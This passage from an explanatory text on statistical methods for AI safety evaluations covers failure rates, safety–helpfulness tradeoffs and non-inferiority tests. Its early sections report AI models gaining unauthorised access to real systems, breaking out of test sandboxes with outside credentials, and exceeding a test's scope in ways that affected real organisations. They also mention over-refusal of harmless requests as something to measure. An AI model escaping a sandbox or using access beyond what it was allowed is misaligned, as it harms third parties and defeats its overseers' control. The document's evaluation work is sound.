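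Finding failures this rare takes a search designed for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than a clean sample of 400, although either pass could have missed something, as the earlier scan did.

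### Comparing failure rates

Counting failures avoids the problem of averaging them away, but small differences between the counts can still be noise. In November 2026, Anthropic released test results for models working in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in these shares of scenarios:

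| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent scenarios per model needed for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 121,000 scenarios per model (7.84 × (0.0300 + 0.0319) / 0.002²). With 1,000 scenarios each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.3 percentage points in favour of Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in favour of Mythos 5.2. Using the same scenarios for both models would narrow that interval if the models tended to fail on the same ones. About twenty scenarios per model would be enough to detect the much larger gap between 3.1% and 39%.

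The results support the claim that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of this sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, but they are no reason to prefer it to Opus 5.5. Two models that break out equally often can also do different amounts of harm, since one might read a harmless file in 3% of scenarios while the other uses a stolen password in 3%.

In an earlier test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, the details of what went wrong mattered more than the rate. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is very wide, from 11% to 35%, but nobody needed a more precise figure to see that something was wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI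 cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and then looks at what happened in the other eight.

### What to report beside the average

The developer in the worked example can publish the distribution of changes next to the average, as in the table at the start of this section. This requires no extra grading, since the judge has already graded every answer. A histogram is enough if it shows the largest drops separately instead of grouping them into a broad category such as "two points or worse".

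The developer should next report how many large changes remain after regrading. If the loss is concentrated in a few answers, 28 answers fell by at least three points and 20 rose by at least three. Regrading both versions' answers to these 48 prompts five times takes 480 judge calls, compared with 800 for the original evaluation. Perhaps 11 of the falls and three of the rises would still be at least three points. The developer should set this three-point cut-off in advance, as with an equivalence margin.

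People then need to read the remaining cases without knowing which version wrote which answer. They can check whether the judge was right that an answer got worse, and they may notice a pattern that the scores don't show, such as eight refusals to questions about drug doses. The developer should test any pattern on new prompts, because a few answers can have something in common by chance. A hundred new questions about doses would show whether the refusals are common, and the developer could use the same questions to test a fix.

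The readers should also look at some pairs that the judge scored about the same, because regrading only catches drops in quality that showed up in the judge's scores. Even if they read 100 random pairs from the other 352 and find nothing wrong, the pairs they didn't read could still include as many as eight bad answers. For harmlessness, it is better for people to read every answer that either version's grades mark as dangerous, and to report how many they confirmed, how severe each one was, and the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out.

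## When a reported safety–helpfulness tradeoff is only noise

The developer in the worked example appears to have traded 0.10 points of helpfulness for 0.20 points of harmlessness. Many readers would readily believe this, because AI researchers have worried since at least 2021 that making a model safer makes it worse at something else.

### From alignment tax to safety tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, discussed the concern that alignment may impose a "tax" on a model's performance. They tested a mild form of alignment, a long prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves well. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, but the two largest wrote better code. The prompt also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, but changes in the test's formatting moved those scores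 much more.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern after training on human preferences. Small models lost performance on standard language tests, while large ones held steady or gained. The paper also reports a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained to predict which answers people would find more helpful did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models.

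In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the loss of reasoning ability after safety training. They fine-tuned a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of immediate refusals. The resulting changes were too large for noise to explain. The model's share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%.

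Later papers apply the term "safety tax" to losses of any size. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This definition works for true performance, but measured scores are noisy, so training that changes nothing still shows a tax half the time. The average tax, counting the zeros, is about 0.4 standard errors. In the worked example with five judges, that is 0.05 points of helpfulness, half of the reported loss.

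### What a tradeoff claim needs

To claim a tradeoff, the developer has to show that harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell, each by more than its margin of error. If the confidence interval for either change includes zero, the data support at most one of the two changes.

Requiring both changes to be significant is strict enough that testing two measures needs no extra correction. If training changed neither measure and the errors are independent, the chance of finding both a significant gain in harmlessness and a significant loss of helpfulness is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. If harmlessness really rose and helpfulness stayed the same, the chance of a false tradeoff is at most 2.5%. But the requirement also lowers power. A test with 80% power for each change has only a 64% chance of detecting both, so many real tradeoffs will go unproven.

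Huang and colleagues also trained three reasoning models on SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each answer, and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The accuracies they report all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 198, the number of questions in GPQA's Diamond subset.

| Model | GPQA accuracy | Change in correct answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
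| s1.1-32B | 58.6% to 51.5% | −14 | 60.4% to 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 55.6% to 54.5% | −2 | 50.7% to 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5% to 41.4% | −16 | 29.5% to 30.5% |

Only s1.1-32B shows a convincing tradeoff. It became much safer, but it answered 21 fewer of the 500 questions on a maths test correctly, a drop that is barely statistically significant. Even here, the average loss of 7.1 points is less precise than it looks, because nearly half of it comes from three questions on AIME, a 30-problem maths competition that has the same weight in the average as the 500-question test.

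DeepSeek 32B became safer too, since a drop of 8.6 percentage points over 1,000 prompts is about twice its margin of error. But its accuracy fell by only two questions out of 198. Even if its results on the other 196 didn't change, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff still holds because this model's safety gain was also small, but the data show a safety gain with no detectable loss of accuracy.

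LIMO 32B lost 16 correct answers and became no safer. If that loss is real, the training only made the model worse.

### Opposite signs

Suppose safety training has no effect on helpfulness or harmlessness, so any measured change in either score is error. Each score is then equally likely to rise or fall. If the errors are independent, one score will rise and the other will fall in half of all comparisons. In a quarter of all comparisons, harmlessness will rise and helpfulness will fall, as in the worked example.

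The share is higher if the errors are negatively correlated. For bell-shaped errors with correlation r, it is

share with opposite signs = arccos(r) / 180°

With r = 0, the angle is 90° and the share of comparisons with opposite signs is one half. With r = −0.5, the angle is 120° and the share is two thirds, so noise alone would produce opposite signs in about thirteen of twenty comparisons. A reviewer might mistake that for a pattern.

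When a judge scores the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two scores can easily be negatively correlated. If a model happens to refuse a few more requests than usual, its harmlessness score rises and its helpfulness score falls. The developer in the worked example avoided this by using separate prompts for each measure.

The errors in the two changes can still be correlated because of the judge. If the new version is more cautious, a judge that scores caution as safe but unhelpful may overrate its harmlessness and underrate its helpfulness. With one judge and 400 prompts, about 88% of the error variance comes from the judge-by-model interaction. If a judge's biases on the two measures had a correlation of −0.57, the errors in the two changes would therefore have a correlation of −0.5.

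### Frontiers among equal checkpoints

Developers often plot the helpfulness and harmlessness of many checkpoints and draw a line through the Pareto frontier, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures. The line always slopes downward, because a checkpoint that was both less helpful and less harmless than another would not be on the frontier.

A downward slope is therefore no evidence of a tradeoff. To see how often noise produces one, take 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors and sort them from the highest helpfulness score to the lowest. The top checkpoint is always on the frontier. The next is on it only if it has the higher harmlessness score of the two, which has a chance of 1/2. The one after that must have the highest harmlessness score of three, a chance of 1/3, and so on. The average number on the frontier is

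1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

The same checkpoint would lead on both measures in only one set out of 20. In the other 19, the developer would see a frontier with at least two points and an apparent choice between safety and helpfulness. If the errors were negatively correlated, the frontier would contain even more checkpoints.

Plotting every checkpoint can help show whether the tradeoff is noise, because equally good checkpoints form a cloud with no trend. The developer can also retest the frontier checkpoints on new prompts. If the frontier came from noise, the checkpoints that seemed most helpful will on average score no higher on helpfulness than the rest.

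### A baseline chosen for its high score

A false loss in helpfulness can also come from how the developer chose the old version. Suppose it had the highest helpfulness score of ten checkpoints that were in fact equally helpful. It ranked first by chance, and its score is too high. If the scoring errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

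The ten checkpoints answered the same 400 prompts, so prompt difficulty affected all of them alike. The standard error for a difference between two versions was 0.08, so each version's own error was 0.08 / √2, or about 0.057. The winner's score is therefore too high by about 1.54 × 0.057, or 0.09 points. When the developer compares the safety-trained version with this score, helpfulness will appear to fall by 0.09 on average even if it hasn't changed, which is close to the 0.10 loss reported in the worked example.

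The developer didn't choose the old version for its harmlessness, so its harmlessness score isn't inflated in the same way. A real safety gain with no loss of helpfulness can then look like a tradeoff. If the developer also picks the safest of ten safety-trained checkpoints, harmlessness will seem to have risen by another 0.09 points.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score tends to inflate that score, so developers can choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that search for information before answering, selected checkpoints on 3,610 validation questions and reported results on different ones. If a checkpoint won partly because of the judge's bias, some inflation will remain on new prompts, so the developer also needs to score it with other judges.

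### Overlapping rubrics

The two scores can also move in opposite directions because their rubrics treat the same feature differently. If the harmlessness rubric added half a point for each opening warning, the warnings that could explain the whole helpfulness loss would also raise harmlessness by 0.10. Users may be no safer and no worse served, even though the judge has applied both rubrics correctly.

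Harmful requests create a more basic conflict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The paper gives the example of a request for advice on becoming a serial killer, where a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. On prompts like this, a model that becomes safer must score lower on helpfulness, even though no legitimate user has lost anything.

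Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, report a small tradeoff that may be partly of this kind. Their model, PACT, classifies the risk in a request before deciding whether to comply, offer a safer alternative or refuse. They compared it with a version that skips the classification, using benchmarks that consist largely of harmful requests:

| | With classification | Without | Difference |
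|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers | 0.959 | 0.927 | −0.032 |
| Helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.259 | 0.285 | +0.026 |
| Combined score (−1 to 1) | 0.201 | 0.178 | −0.023 |

Si and colleagues describe this as a 10.0% improvement in helpfulness, offset by a 3.3% drop in safety. Helpfulness rose by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 10.0% only because the starting score was low. Compliance with harmful requests could account for most of the increase. If the additional unsafe answers, 3.2% of all answers, each scored 0.7 higher for helpfulness, the average would rise by 0.022.

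They also say that the combined score captures the tradeoff precisely. That score multiplies each answer's helpfulness by +1 if the answer is safe and −1 if it is not, so it adds no information to the two measures it combines. Elsewhere they call combined scores of 0.201 and 0.205 equivalent, without saying how large a gap would count as a difference. They give no error bars for the comparison. The safety difference would be significant with about 400 independent prompts per version, and the benchmarks together probably have more than that. But there is no sign that they repeated the training runs, so the safety difference could also come from chance variation in training. The results are consistent with a real tradeoff but don't establish that there is one.

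Even on ordinary requests, a developer could report that safety training reduced or improved helpfulness, depending on which tests they chose. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested models trained to score answers using examples of either helpful or harmless behaviour. The models trained on helpful examples did better on standard tests of helpfulness, while those trained on harmless examples did better on tests where the worse answer looks helpful but is misleading or imprecise.

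### A tradeoff that noise doesn't explain

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of a tradeoff. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools, such as a hospital's record system. Two AI judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Plaut trained four open-weight models on pairs of better and worse attempts at half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The training targeted safety, helpfulness, one then the other in either order, or both together, at two strengths. Plaut ran each of the 40 combinations on three random splits of the tasks. There were two judges, and each model was graded by the one whose scores it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't score higher just by learning its training judge's quirks.

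Plotting each combination's change in safety against its change in helpfulness gave a downward-sloping line with an R² of 0.77, so the line accounts for 77% of the variance in the safety changes. With 40 independent points and no real relationship, R² would exceed 0.10 only about 5% of the time. The points aren't fully independent, because they share models and tasks, but a second set of runs that adjusted more of each model's parameters gave a similar R² of 0.75.

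The artefacts above don't explain this result. The changes were large, often close to a full point on a four-step scale. Plaut plotted every combination, not just those on a frontier, and the starting models were published ones that nobody had picked because of a lucky score on this test.

Plaut also deleted every reference to safety from ToolEmu's helpfulness instructions, without adding anything. The original instructions essentially asked whether the model had completed the task safely, so a dangerous action would have lowered both scores, which could have hidden a tradeoff. With the revised instructions, the two scores had almost no correlation across the attempts used for training (R² = 0.01). The later downward line is therefore unlikely to come from the wording alone.

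The size of the tradeoff is less certain than its existence. Plaut's appendix gives separate results for each judge, and averaging them over the four models for the stronger version of safety-only training gives:

| Judge | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.97 | −0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.12 | −0.48 |

Each point gained in safety came with a loss of about one point in helpfulness under one judge and less than half a point under the other. The models in the two rows were trained on scores from different judges, so the training may explain some of this difference. Under GPT-5 mini, five of the 40 trained models scored above their starting model on both measures, though most of the helpfulness gains were tiny.

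Users may also not mind some of the helpfulness loss. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug without saying how large. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which earned 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After training, it asked for the correct dose, which most doctors would probably prefer, and earned 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

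The study also doesn't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Under Plaut's rubrics, a model that gathers the missing information and then acts can earn full marks on both measures. GPT-5.1 came fairly close, averaging about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety across the two judges. Models trained on both goals together fell on the same tradeoff line as the others, but Plaut had far fewer examples for that training and used one training method, one benchmark and four fairly small models. Helpfulness training was also weak, and at the stronger setting it left the four models' average helpfulness almost unchanged. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss of capability from safety training, including a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during that training.

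### Claims that safety came at no cost

Researchers can make the opposite mistake by finding no significant loss and reporting that there was no loss. To support that claim, they need a non-inferiority test, the one-sided form of the equivalence test.

Medical researchers use these tests when a new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, for which patients might accept slightly less benefit. The tests suit safety training for the same reason, and the margin is the largest loss of helpfulness that the developer would accept for the expected safety gain. A new version that passes may still be slightly less helpful, so the developer can report "no important loss" but not "no loss".

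The worked example has a margin of 0.4 points. For an 80% chance of passing when helpfulness hasn't changed, the standard error must be at most 0.4 / 2.8, or 0.143. Five judges and about 225 prompts are enough to reach this. With only one judge, no number of prompts is enough, because the judge-by-model interaction alone gives a standard error of 0.21.

A poor judge can also make the test too easy to pass. If the judge's errors shrink every gap, a true loss of 0.5 points may be measured as 0.3 and pass. The developer can guard against this by making some saved answers worse, for example by deleting a necessary step, and checking that the judge's scores fall about as much as people's scores do.

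Zhan and colleagues' claim about *SafeSearch* would be stronger with a margin. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information, rewarding either correct answers alone or correct answers and safe behaviour together. The safety rewards lowered the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, from 36.3% to 0.2%. They describe accuracy on ordinary questions as comparable:

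| Test | Questions | Accuracy rewards only | With safety rewards | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 500 | 54.9% | 54.9% | ±6.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 500 | 38.3% | 39.8% | ±6.0 points |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 38.7% | 40.8% | ±12.1 points |

These margins of error are calculated as if each model had answered a different set of questions, and only once. Comparing the models' answers question by question and using all three of Zhan and colleagues' runs would probably narrow the margins. With the current margins, only the HotpotQA result rules out a loss of five points. The Bamboogle gain, which Zhan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model generalises better, amounts to fewer than three questions.

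The safety gain is far too large to be noise, so the study supports "much safer, with no sign of lost accuracy". Its judged helpfulness scores are harder to interpret because, like OpenAI's, they average only the safe answers. On WildTeaming, a set of 500 adversarial prompts, this average fell from 2.88 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 4. But only about 64 of the original model's answers were safe, compared with about 490 of the new model's, so the two averages mostly cover different prompts. Counting every unsafe answer as zero, which is closer to what the training rewarded, raises the average from about 0.37 to 2.12. Whether helpfulness appears to fall or rise therefore depends on how unsafe answers are scored. Comparing helpfulness on the prompts that both models answered safely would be fairer than either method.

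In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that their safety gains come at "virtually no cost" to core capabilities. They started with a model modified to answer harmful requests, then trained it to criticise and revise its own drafts. They didn't set a margin for how small a loss had to be to count as negligible, but one of their results supports the claim anyway. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 4.09%, apparently in percentage points. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the margin of error for a difference is at most about ±3.8 points, so the data rule out any loss on this test. They report similar gains on two other question-answering tests. These results are weak evidence of how well the model gives open-ended help with writing or advice.

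Dineen and colleagues also had a judge count how often models refused 200 harmless requests. Their model refused 0.67% (about one), while a model trained for the same number of steps with a standard method refused 4.8% (about ten). They report a one-sided p-value of 0.006, and an exact test on counts of one and ten gives almost the same result. They generated three answers to each request but used 200 as the sample size, which avoids overstating the evidence. The difference is probably real, although a two-sided test would be more usual and the estimate rests on very few refusals.

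### The verdict on the worked example

The developer can interpret the two changes in three ways, depending on which errors they count. All the intervals below use 400 prompts per measure.

| Errors counted | Helpfulness, −0.10 | Harmlessness, +0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −0.26 to +0.06 | +0.04 to +0.36 |
| Prompts and one judge | −0.54 to +0.34 | −0.24 to +0.64 |
| Prompts and five judges | −0.34 to +0.14 | −0.04 to +0.44 |

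With one judge's error included, the data support neither a tradeoff nor a safety gain with no loss of helpfulness. The point estimates suggest a tradeoff if the intervals are ignored. A reader who looks only at the top row, where the safety gain is significant and the helpfulness loss is not, might conclude that safety improved with no loss of helpfulness.

The five-judge design gives the most useful result. It rules out a helpfulness loss large enough to delay the release, but its harmlessness interval includes zero, so the developer has shown neither a tradeoff nor a harmlessness gain without a loss of helpfulness.

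With no prior opinion about the changes, there is about a 95% chance that harmlessness rose and a 79% chance that helpfulness fell. If the errors are independent, there is about a 75% chance that both happened, so a tradeoff is more likely than not. If there is a tradeoff, the loss of helpfulness is almost certainly too small to affect the release.

The developer could therefore reasonably release the new version if people have checked the largest individual changes and found nothing dangerous, but it would be premature to announce that the new version is safer. The developer could test that claim with 2,500 new harmlessness prompts and ten judges, which would lower the standard error to about 0.074. If the true gain is 0.20, this test has about a 77% chance of detecting it. The developer would still need experts' severity ratings to learn whether a gain of 0.20 makes any practical difference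 to safety.
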